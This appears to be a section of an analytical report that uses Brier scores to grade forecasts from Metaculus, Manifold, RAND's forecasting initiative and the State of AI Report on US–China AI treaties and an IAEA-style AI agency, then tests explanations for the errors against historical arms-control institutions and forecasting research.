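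## Scoring the forecasts that gave a probability or were later graded

Hardly any of the expectations about treaties, summits and talks included a probability. Most of the exceptions come from forecasting platforms, where users estimated the chances of a US–China dialogue, a US–China treaty, an agency like the IAEA and a new safety organisation. A few annual reports make predictions without probabilities but grade them a year later.

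### How the Brier score works

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave an 80% chance that governments would sign a treaty scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they signed it and 0.8² = 0.64 if they did not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than giving every event a 50% chance.

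The formula gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has probability p but states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. For example, someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.16 if they state 20%, about 0.18 if they state 5%, and 0.25 if they state 50%.

A single score reveals little about skill. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, the forecaster gets a very poor score of 0.90, even if the chance really was 5%. To test calibration, a scorer needs many forecasts to check whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

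### A 1% chance of a dialogue

Foretell, a crowd forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined a larger programme called INFER in January 2022, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. INFER is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. At the end of January 2022, INFER asked whether the United States and China would announce, within six months, "an ongoing bilateral dialog mechanism" with emerging technologies such as AI as a core component. The question was based on the National Security Commission on AI's proposal for such a dialogue.

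In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022), 80 forecasters made 282 forecasts, and their final combined probability of an announcement was 1.01%. The question closed on 29 June without one, so the crowd scored 0.0101², or about 0.0001.

That is almost perfect, but the 1.01% was the forecast at closing, when there was no time left for an announcement. Earlier forecasts seem to have been less confident. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that the best individual had a relative Brier score of −0.0054. If this is the individual's score minus the crowd's, the crowd's score must have averaged at least 0.0054 over the life of the question, because a Brier score cannot be below zero. For that, the crowd must at some point have given the dialogue a chance of at least 5%, or 7% if the platform counts the error on only one of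 the two answers.

The initiative lists no scored period after June 2022, so there is no record of what the same people expected later. If they had given 1% in each of the four half-years from January 2022 to December 2023, the implied chance of a dialogue in at least one of them would have been about 4% (1 − 0.99⁴). Biden and Xi agreed on talks in November 2023, in the last of the four periods. The four forecasts would therefore have scored 0.0001 three times and 0.9801 once, for an average of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A forecaster who gave 10% in each period would have averaged 0.21.

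One event can't prove bad miscalibration, though this looks like it. A scorer who checks 25 unrelated forecasts of 4% has a 64% chance of finding at least one that came true, and people will remember that one. The agreement is still some evidence against the 1% figure. If the real chance was 10% per half-year, the probability of an agreement within two years was 34%, almost nine times as high as under the 1% assumption. A scorer who initially thought the 1% rate was nine times as likely as the 10% rate would now consider them about equally likely.

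The calculation also uses a constant 1% chance per half-year, which nobody is known to have forecast. At 5% per half-year, the chance over two years would be 18.5%, and the agreement would have been only mildly surprising. The agreement might not have met the criteria anyway. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the Geneva talks the first official bilateral dialogue on AI, but a strict judge could have ruled that a single meeting was not an "ongoing" mechanism.

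### Other questions with a known answer

Metaculus users answered two similar questions about a US–China treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In October 2024, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* showed a 1% chance for 2025. The question resolved as No before 2025 was over, so it probably concerned the start of that year, less than three months after the forecast. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asked whether both countries would sign such a treaty before 2025. It also showed 1%, but in January 2025, after that period had ended.

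In a third, conditional version, 11 Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. The first condition came true and no treaty followed. Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast because nobody can know what would have happened without a ban or forced sale.

Manifold's users instead trade shares with play money, and the price of a share that pays out if the answer is Yes serves as a probability. *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* had a price of 29% about a month before the deadline, even though Yes required signatures from states with at least half the world's population and governments had not opened negotiations. Betting on No would have been profitable, but the market had only nine traders. Another market concerned the London watchdog that Downing Street had considered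 in 2023. Manifold's *Which country or union will be the first* lists it among its related questions, with a price of 8% in December 2025 and a deadline of 1 January. Neither the treaty nor the watchdog existed by its deadline.

| Event | Source and date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on emerging technologies | RAND Forecasting Initiative, June 2022 | 80 | 1.01% | No | 0.0001 |
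| US and China party to an AI treaty, 2025 | Metaculus, October 2024 | – | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI treaty signed by both before 2025 | Metaculus, January 2025 | 19 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US–China AI treaty, if TikTok is banned or sold | Metaculus, undated | 11 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Autonomous weapons treaty by 23 March 2025 | Manifold, February 2025 | 9 | 29% | No | 0.0841 |
| Watchdog in London by 1 January 2026 | Manifold, December 2025 | – | 8% | No | 0.0064 |

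The scores are mostly excellent, but they are poor evidence of foresight. None of the six events happened, so a person who answered 0% every time would have a perfect record without knowing anything about AI or diplomacy. The forecasts could also err only by being too high, so they cannot show whether forecasters tend to miss the steps that do happen.

At least two relevant questions resolved as Yes, but the probabilities forecasters gave beforehand are missing. Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* resolved as Yes for 2026. In *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, RyanBeck (2023) asked how many of the companies that published policies before the Bletchley summit would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct. The answer "1" resolved as Yes, and "4" and "5" resolved as No.

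Late forecasts improve the scores further. Suppose a crowd gives a treaty 40% for nine months of a year and 2% for the last three, and no treaty is reached. The final figure scores 0.0004, but the average score over the year is 0.12, 300 times as high. It is fairer to score each question's probability on a fixed date, such as a year before the deadline, or to average the score over the whole time the question is open. Neither is possible if a platform displays only the last figure.

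### Open questions about a US–China treaty

For 2030, the forecast probability that the United States and China would be party to a treaty was 20% in October 2024 and 16% when *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of Metaculus questions, listed it in 2025. In the same collection, the version of the question that required only signatures was at 26%, down from 35% in January 2025.

Some of this ten-point gap makes sense, because ratification can come long after signature. But only 22 people answered the stricter question and 26 the looser one, and they were not necessarily the same people, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

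By June 2026, the forecast for 2030 was 12%, from 31 forecasters, under the title "US-China AI Treaty", which could refer to either question. The forecast had fallen from 20% in less than two years if the title refers to the stricter question, or from 35% if it refers to signing. Either way, forecasters had become less confident in an early treaty, though they still gave 45% for 2040.

Forecasters gave lower odds to agreements that would restrain developers, and more forecasters answered those questions. In June 2026, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance to the US and China signing a treaty before 2030 that limits artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Metaculus also showed 144 forecasters giving a 9% chance to the two countries agreeing before 2029 to limit frontier AI. The second figure can reasonably be higher despite its earlier deadline, since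 an agreement does not have to be a treaty.

All these figures predate the two governments agreeing on a dialogue in September 2026. They may have risen since, but the agreement did not limit what either country's companies can build, so it should not have changed the last two figures much.

The 350 foreign policy specialists surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also saw a US–China agreement as the most likely route to binding rules. Asked how AI governance would look by 2035, more than 80% expected it to be fragmented. That percentage is a share of respondents, not a probability, so it can't be used to calculate a Brier score. If every respondent thought fragmentation was 60% likely, 100% would expect it, but the probability they gave it would still be 60%.

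### Open questions about new institutions

In October 2023, Metaculus opened a question on whether an agency like the IAEA would exist before 2030 to oversee transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) put the probability at 50% in December 2024, with 69 forecasters and a range of 20% to 65%. The UN's advisers had declined to recommend such an agency in September 2024.

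Other forecasters gave very different answers to the same question at about the same time. In a separate Metaculus version, *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA*, six people forecast 30% but guessed that the crowd would give 40%. On Manifold the price was 73% in November 2024, according to the related questions in Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*. If governments do not found an agency by the deadline, the 30% forecast will score 0.09, the larger Metaculus crowd's 50% will score 0.25 and Manifold's 73% will score 0.53. If they do, the scores will be 0.49, 0.25 and 0.07 respectively. Some members of the larger Metaculus crowd were far more sceptical than others.

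The Metaculus figure had changed little by June 2026, when it was 47% with 87 forecasters. Metaculus also displayed 42% with 86 forecasters around the same time, so a difference of a few points means very little. The Manifold price for the same question had dropped to 66% by December 2025. China and 28 other countries signed the agreement for WAICO the month after the latest Metaculus figures. WAICO has no known inspection powers, so whoever resolves the question may have to decide whether it counts as oversight.

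Expectations of a less powerful body were similar. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) showed a 46.4% chance that a new international organisation focused on AI safety, with at least three G7 countries taking part, would exist before 2029. The forecast was 40% in October 2025, when it appeared beside RyanBeck's question on the G7 code, and 49% in June 2026, with 90 forecasters. *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* showed 35% with 86 forecasters, probably between those dates.

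Forecasters listed American opposition among the factors against the organisation. It would be a serious but not decisive obstacle, since three of the other six G7 members could meet the criterion without the United States. Forecasters also said an AI-related disaster could force governments to cooperate.

On the September 2025 question about the forecast itself, the 84 participants, who could include bots, gave a 43% chance that the forecast for the safety organisation would be above 52% eight days later. It was not, so their Brier score was 0.185. That score measures how well they predicted other forecasters, so it does not belong in a table about governance.

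### Markets with loose or faulty criteria

Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* stood at 64% in December 2025, with 20 traders, down from 66% six months earlier. The market is on whether a body modelled on the IAEA will enter into force by 30 May 2027. The creator set the deadline four years after a public letter on AI safety of 30 May 2023. The IAEA came into being less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953.

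The criteria contain a mistake that could decide the result. They require at least two authoritative news sources to be available "by May 31, 2023", but the market cites a news story from June 2023. Taken literally, this deadline would prevent the market from ever resolving as Yes. The creator presumably meant 2027, and traders seem to have assumed so.

With that date corrected, the criteria become very loose. The body must come into legal force, but it need not include the United States or China. Two news sources must describe it as similar to the IAEA, and reports that disagree do not count against it. An organisation with no inspectors could therefore meet the criteria if two news sources made the comparison. The December price would score 0.13 if the market resolved Yes, but a Yes would not show that governments had founded the kind of agency OpenAI's leaders proposed.

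The prices are also hard to reconcile with one another. In December 2025, traders gave only a 40% chance to a global AI organisation responsible for safety and regulation by the end of 2028. A watchdog like the IAEA would normally count as such an organisation, so the chance of one by May 2027 should be no higher than 40%. A watchdog without the United States or China might not count as "global", but thin trading explains the mismatch at least as well. Manifold reports that its probabilities are on average within four percentage points of the true ones, but that average covers the whole site and is weak evidence about the accuracy of a market with 20 traders.

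Loose wording affects other markets as well. Traders in one gave a 78% probability that at least 25 nations would develop and enforce unified AI standards by 2035. Going by the title alone, someone could argue that the EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, already comes close. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) is worded much more strictly. The two governments would have to commit jointly to a specific, named set of tests or protocols by the end of 2027, and a minister or a direct deputy on each side would have to endorse the text. Recognising each other's separate standards would not count.

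That market had a price of 25% in May 2026, but no one had traded on it. An automated system had written the question from a research paper and estimated the chance at 7%. Because the 25% was not anyone's forecast, including it in a tally would unfairly worsen the record of crowd forecasts.

The table shows what the open questions would score either way.

| Event | Source and date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
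|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA before 2030 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 69 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The same | Manifold, December 2025 | – | 66% | 0.116 | 0.436 |
| The same | Metaculus, June 2026 | 87 | 47% | 0.281 | 0.221 |
| Safety organisation with three G7 countries before 2029 | Metaculus, September 2025 | – | 46.4% | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| The same | Metaculus, June 2026 | 90 | 49% | 0.260 | 0.240 |
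| US and China party to an AI treaty, 2030 | Metaculus, October 2024 | – | 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| The same | Metaculus, 2025 | 22 | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| AI treaty signed by both before 2030 | Metaculus, 2025 | 26 | 26% | 0.548 | 0.068 |
| "US-China AI Treaty", 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 31 | 12% | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% | 0.828 | 0.008 |
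| US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 110 | 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| Watchdog like the IAEA in force by 30 May 2027 | Manifold, December 2025 | 20 | 64% | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Global AI organisation by the end of 2028 | Manifold, December 2025 | – | 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Global Partnership on AI active in 2031 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 14 | 33% | 0.449 | 0.109 |

Scores from different rows are not comparable because some questions are harder than others. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 5% chance will score 0.05 on average, while an equally good forecaster who correctly gives an event a 47% chance will average 0.25. Comparing forecasters is fair when they all answer the same question on the same date, as the three groups nearly did on the agency in late 2024.

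### Yearly predictions that their authors graded

The annual State of AI Report (2026) closes with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades each as a hit, a partial or a miss. The report has graded 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The 2025 predictions did worst on full hits, with two out of ten, though half were partials.

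None of the 69 predictions came with a probability, so they cannot be given Brier scores. Treating them all as certainties and counting partial successes as failures would give an average of 0.52, a very poor score, but the forecasters never claimed to be certain and often chose unlikely events on purpose.

Geopolitics was one of the two weakest subjects, at 38% in the editions up to 2024. That figure comes from only four predictions, which were about a research breakthrough in China, a blocked company takeover, money for defence start-ups and foreign state investment in an American laboratory. Because there were so few, and none concerned an international institution, the figure is weak evidence that international governance is unusually hard to predict. Only three of the 69 predictions in the full list, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), deal directly with international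 governance or states' diplomatic positions on AI.

| Edition | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2025 | A deepfake or an AI agent's cyberattack leads to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN | Partial |
| 2025 | "AI neutrality" emerges as a foreign policy doctrine | Miss |

State of AI Report graded the 2023 prediction a hit because the Bletchley and Seoul summits had produced only voluntary commitments. Its longer explanation adds that there was no binding global enforcement regime. Neither explanation mentions the Council of Europe's convention, which had opened for signature about a month before the 2024 edition came out.

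The hit is still defensible, because the convention bound nobody at the time. But "limited" is vague enough that a lot of diplomacy could have taken place without making the prediction wrong. If the 2023 edition had predicted that no binding AI treaty would open for signature within a year, that prediction would have been a miss. The authors write that predicting "nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". Their only full hit on international governance is close to that kind of prediction.

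They graded the prediction of an emergency debate "partial" because AI risks reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, though they could not establish that an attack had triggered an emergency debate. This seems generous, because the Council had already debated AI in July 2023 and the bolder parts of the prediction did not happen. They acknowledge that they grade their own work and advise readers to treat partial grades with suspicion. The three predictions score 50% if the debate gets half credit and 33% if it gets none. Three cases are too few for either rate to mean much.

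The "AI neutrality" prediction failed more clearly. Countries that could not, or did not, develop their own AI were expected to adopt neutrality as a new doctrine. There was some discussion of neutral AI hubs, but no government adopted such a doctrine on the grounds that it had no AI of its own.

The authors attribute many of their misses to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction would also lose the mark for date under the four tests.

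None of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition concerns a treaty, a summit or an international body, so the 2027 grades will add nothing on international governance. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2024* (2025), the first in an annual series from an Indian research centre, compares national policies, companies' self-regulation and international efforts involving several kinds of participant. It ends with predictions for the coming year in these areas. Predictions of this kind would have to name an institution and a date, and preferably give a probability, to be more useful to later scorers than those in the State of AI Report.

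## Testing explanations for the errors

The sponsors of the scientific panel were roughly right about the institution but expected it about six years too soon. Many of the other errors may also be errors of timing, if international institutions take longer to set up than their advocates think. Other possible explanations are that states accept forums and reports far more readily than inspections, or that leaders change course in ways nobody can foresee by extending a trend. Some of the errors may also come from the sample, because people remember bold predictions and forget cautious ones.

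### How long comparable institutions took

The IAEA was founded 11 years after the Baruch Plan of 1946 and about three and a half years after Eisenhower's more modest proposal of December 1953, so how long it took depends on which proposal counts as the first serious one.

The climate panel formed faster. Scientists began bringing climate change to diplomats' attention in the 1980s (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, *Predicting Paris*, 2016), and the panel was founded in 1988, so forming it took at most eight years.

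The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took much longer to create. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, commits its parties to seek "early agreement" on a ban on chemical weapons. That ban entered into force 25 years later, in 1997. Unlike the IAEA, the OPCW had strong inspection powers from the start.

In the failed case, countries tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. An expert group began studying possible methods in 1991, and the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. The convention has been in force for 51 years without inspectors.

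| Institution | First serious proposal | Founding | Years taken | Real powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1946 or 1953 | 1957 | 11 or 3½ | Model inspection agreement in the early 1970s |
| Climate panel | 1980s | 1988 | 8 at most | Advice only |
| OPCW | 1972 at the latest | 1997 | At least 25 | Inspections from the start |
| Inspections for biological weapons | 1991 at the latest | Never | – | None |
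| UN scientific panel on AI | March 2018 | August 2025 | 7½ | Advice only |
| Inspection agency for AI | May 2023 | Not founded | 3½ so far | None |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | July 2015 | No treaty | 11 so far | None |

About as much time has passed since OpenAI's leaders called for an AI agency as passed between Eisenhower's proposal and the creation of the IAEA. The absence of an AI agency is therefore no surprise, even by the count that makes the IAEA look fastest. The scientific panel looks slow for a body that only gives advice, but the eight months its sponsors allowed, from the mandate of December 2018 to the summit in August 2019, were unrealistic anyway. The three and a half years that Guterres allowed for a weapons treaty were also unrealistic, given how long the chemical weapons ban took.

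Some institutions also gain powers long after their founding. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, opened in 1958 under a 1948 convention. Audits of how its members apply the rules became compulsory only in 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Klein and Patrick. The organization still has no way to enforce its rules.

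Negotiations tend to take longer as more countries join. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. The paper argues that talks about new technologies are especially slow if a few states have much more at stake than the others, or if companies know much more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

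These comparisons probably make institutions look faster than they are. A lead time can be calculated only for a body that exists, so the average leaves out every plan that governments abandoned.

Slowness explains the missed target dates well, but not why some steps came quickly. Britain organised the Bletchley summit in about five months, and China's proposal for WAICO became a signed agreement in a year, though neither step created any inspection rights.

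### What made inspections acceptable

Three of the five security agreements that Wasil and colleagues examined provide for inspections. The IAEA and the OPCW send international inspectors. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces directly. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, have no inspectors.

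States have therefore accepted intrusive powers, even over their most dangerous weapons. Wasil and colleagues point to several conditions that seem to have helped:

- Leading states received a large say. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, and the OPCW's 41-member council reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in each region.
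- Members got something in return, namely help with nuclear energy or with peaceful chemistry.
- The rules limited what inspectors could expose or how they could be used. Any member of the OPCW can request a surprise inspection of another, which the target cannot refuse, but three-quarters of the council can stop it within 12 hours.
- States saw the danger as serious enough to justify the intrusion.

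The START treaties suggest that reciprocity matters too. Under START I, inspectors could stay permanently at certain sites and search any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Each side accepted this because it had the same rights over the other. But the arrangement depended on relations between the two governments. Russia stopped inspections under the latest treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

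Five cases can't show which of these conditions are necessary, and the failed one suggests that the list may be incomplete. That case involved biological weapons, which are certainly dangerous enough. Wasil and colleagues say the United States rejected inspections in 2001 because inspectors might expose proprietary information and because a state could still hide a weapons programme in places it had no duty to declare. The American ambassador gave the second reason at the time. If the ambassador was sincere, states also need to believe that inspections will work.

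It is disputed whether compliance with limits on AI can be checked. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that checking could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Scharre and Lamberth, whose work is also in the review, favour limits on specific military capabilities that both sides want to restrict and can verify. Neither work describes a method that governments have already tested on one another.

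The other conditions are mostly missing as well. Nobody has offered the United States or China a privileged seat in an inspection agency, and WAICO offers help but has no known inspections.

The marks fit this explanation closely. The calls for a nuclear-style agency, a weapons treaty and red lines all got 0 for powers. Forums and reports scored much higher, though partly because their sponsors had asked for so little.

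After only a few years, it is hard to tell whether governments are reluctant to create an international AI agency or just slow. If they founded one with inspectors in 2035, that would suggest that the people who called for an agency in 2023 were merely early. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and still has no inspectorate, suggests that waiting does not always help.

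### Leaders who change course

Knowing the results of American elections would not have been enough to predict every reversal in US policy on AI diplomacy. The United States turned against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons after a change of president. But it joined the Global Partnership on AI after refusing, endorsed the New Delhi declaration after staying out of the Paris one, and restarted talks with China after leaving them dormant, all without a change of president.

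Research on forecasting suggests that such turns are harder to foresee than slow developments. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

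| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a change in 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Average forecast | Too high | Too low |

Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. On average, forecasts were too high for nuclear weapons and too low for borders, though the underestimates for borders were statistically significant only for forecasts five years ahead.

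A plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years of work, much of which specialists can follow, whereas a border can move after a sudden war or a deal between two leaders. Setting up an AI inspection agency would be more like building a nuclear programme, because governments would have to negotiate its statute and hire its staff. A bilateral dialogue is more like a border change, because two presidents can start or stop one quickly.

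The study has serious limits. It had few participants, who made about one judgement a minute, and 65% of their answers were zero because the scale had steps of ten percentage points. None of the questions concerned international institutions. Tetlock's earlier and larger project is more directly relevant to changes of government. Specialists in that project struggled to predict changes of leader and policy more accurately than simple base rates (the frequency of past events).

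Tetlock and colleagues also found that people tend to raise their probabilities too little as the forecast period gets longer. People would therefore underestimate the chance of steps such as a US–China dialogue, which can look very unlikely in any one half-year but much less so over several years.

*Predicting Paris* is the closest test of forecasts about a treaty negotiation. Sprinz and colleagues invited 104 climate experts to predict the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and 38 replied, more than two months before the conference. The experts predicted the outcome of 13 issues on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers also ran two computer models of the bargaining, one of them in two versions, and later placed the actual outcomes on the same scales.

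| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 |
| Experts taken individually | 20.8 |
| Model of trading concessions, within related issues | 18.6 |
| Model of trading concessions, across all issues | 24.4 |
| Model of bargaining with threats | 19.5 |

The experts' average was below the coded outcome on nine of the 13 issues. Their largest error was on the goal for cutting emissions by 2100, which they put at 33 and the researchers coded at 80. This looks like under-prediction, at least on issues where a higher number meant a more ambitious agreement. Experts had reason to be cautious in 2015 because the previous attempt at a global deal, in Copenhagen in 2009, had failed, as two forecasting models had predicted. Five days after the survey closed, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping personally committed to an agreement in a joint statement.

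The whole difference can't be attributed to the statement, because most of the experts who replied were from Western countries and the outcome itself was ambiguous. Sprinz and colleagues asked outside experts to code the finished agreement, and the answers of the six who did so ranged over more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers used their own coding instead.

People extend trends anyway because predicting no change usually works, and missing a rare change does little harm to a forecaster's average score. The crowd at the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, by the time the question closed, gave a 94% chance that Russia and Ukraine would reach no agreement before 20 July 2025, and it was right. Language models may have a similar weakness. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research by Yuan and colleagues in which models changed their forecasts too little,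 and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived, though newer models may do better.

Leaders' changes of course explain the uneven record of the US–China talks well. They are much less useful for explaining why calls for an inspection agency and a weapons treaty all fell short, because unpredictable changes should sometimes have produced more than people asked for. Leaders' choices also matter less where a majority can decide, as when the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel although the United States voted against it.

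### Bold calls and forgotten cautions

The comparison with the IAEA can help test for selection bias, because Hatz searched academic databases and the web with fixed search terms rather than starting from famous quotations. She reviewed the 43 works that met her criteria, and most of those that discussed an "IAEA for AI" also stressed its limitations. Critics did the same in newspapers and magazines, including the *Wall Street Journal* and *Foreign Affairs*.

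The doubts were therefore public from early on, and many of the people who studied the idea of an agency thought it would need heavy changes. Someone who remembers only the proposal by OpenAI's leaders will wrongly conclude that observers in 2023 widely expected an agency. Hatz may even have understated the doubt, because her criteria excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or engaged too little with nuclear history, which would have ruled out a short article that simply dismissed the comparison.

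This evidence also has a weakness, because a scholar can stress the limits of a model and still expect governments to adopt a version of it. Hatz counted arguments, and almost none of them included a date or a probability.

Selection can't explain all the errors either. Tetlock and colleagues scored a fixed list of questions, including all the countries on it, and still found that forecasters expected too much nuclear proliferation. The open Metaculus question about an agency like the IAEA is another useful check, because nobody chose its nearly even odds in hindsight for being bold. If there is no such agency by 2030, the forecasters will have expected too much, regardless of how many cautious articles have been forgotten.

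### Who foresaw the overall shape

Some scholars made predictions about the whole field rather than a single body. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI needed a central organisation like the World Trade Organization, or could manage with a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and rules. They found that a central body would have more political power, and that poorer countries and civil society groups could follow one forum more cheaply than many. But it would take a long time to build, and companies could capture it or new technology could overtake it. They thought a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

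They took no side on the design but predicted that "for now fragmentation will likely persist". They also warned that a central body would probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. What governments have since built fits that warning well. The UN's panel and Dialogue are open to the world and bind nobody, while the Council of Europe's treaty, which would bind its parties, has one ratification.

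In March 2024, Klein and Patrick expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. They argued that AI raises too many different problems for one body, that different problems need different members, and that progress can begin without treaties. They also thought that gaps and duplication were likely, and that governments could choose whichever forum suited them or set up rivals to the ones they disliked.

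As of December 2026, international AI governance is clearly a regime complex, in which the UN's two bodies, the OECD's reporting framework, the summits and WAICO exist side by side and none has authority over the others.

None of the predictions in the table had a deadline or covered powers, so only the test for form applies. The best score for a prediction that a step will not happen is again 0.

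| Prediction | How firmly | Position in December 2026 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation will persist (Cihon and colleagues, 2020) | "Likely", and only "for now" | No central body | 1 |
| A regime complex will emerge (Klein and Patrick, 2024) | "Likely" | Many overlapping bodies, none in charge | 1 |
| Standards will develop in both UN bodies and narrower coalitions (Klein and Patrick, 2024) | "Likely" | UN, G7 and OECD efforts continue side by side | 1 |
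| The Global Partnership will become an authoritative scientific body soon (Klein and Patrick, 2024) | "Unlikely" | It merged with the OECD's work in July 2024 | 0 (best possible) |

Two of Klein and Patrick's other statements are too vague to judge right or wrong. They wrote that treaties would be "impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term". The Council of Europe adopted its treaty two months later, but one treaty does not contradict a claim about "many" issues. They also thought a permanent scientific body might develop from the report commissioned at Bletchley. The UN created its scientific panel separately, and the report continues alongside it.

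These forecasts deserve full marks, but they were easy to get right. Cihon and colleagues note that without a world government there will always be some fragmentation, and in 2020 they could already list a dozen or so international bodies working on AI. Only an unusually rapid transfer of authority to one organisation would have proved them wrong. Klein and Patrick's forecast also partly described the present. Seven months later, Csernatoni wrote in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) of "a complex web of competing initiatives". Roberts, Hine and colleagues already saw "a promising foundation of international regimes" that same year, in *Global AI governance*. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* likewise treats the regime complex as something that exists and is changing.

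The scholars who favoured a central body mostly called for one without predicting that it would be created. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018. In 2019 Kemp, Cihon, Maas and others asked the UN for centralised agencies to coordinate policy. A year later Kemp, Cihon and Maas wrote that fragmentation would likely persist, so it would be unfair to count their 2019 proposal as a failed forecast.

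Manifold traders came closest to predicting a central body, as they thought an agency like the IAEA was more likely than not before 2030. Such an agency would not necessarily prove Klein and Patrick wrong. It could inspect data centres as one more part of the regime complex, while other institutions continued to handle standards, human rights and weapons.
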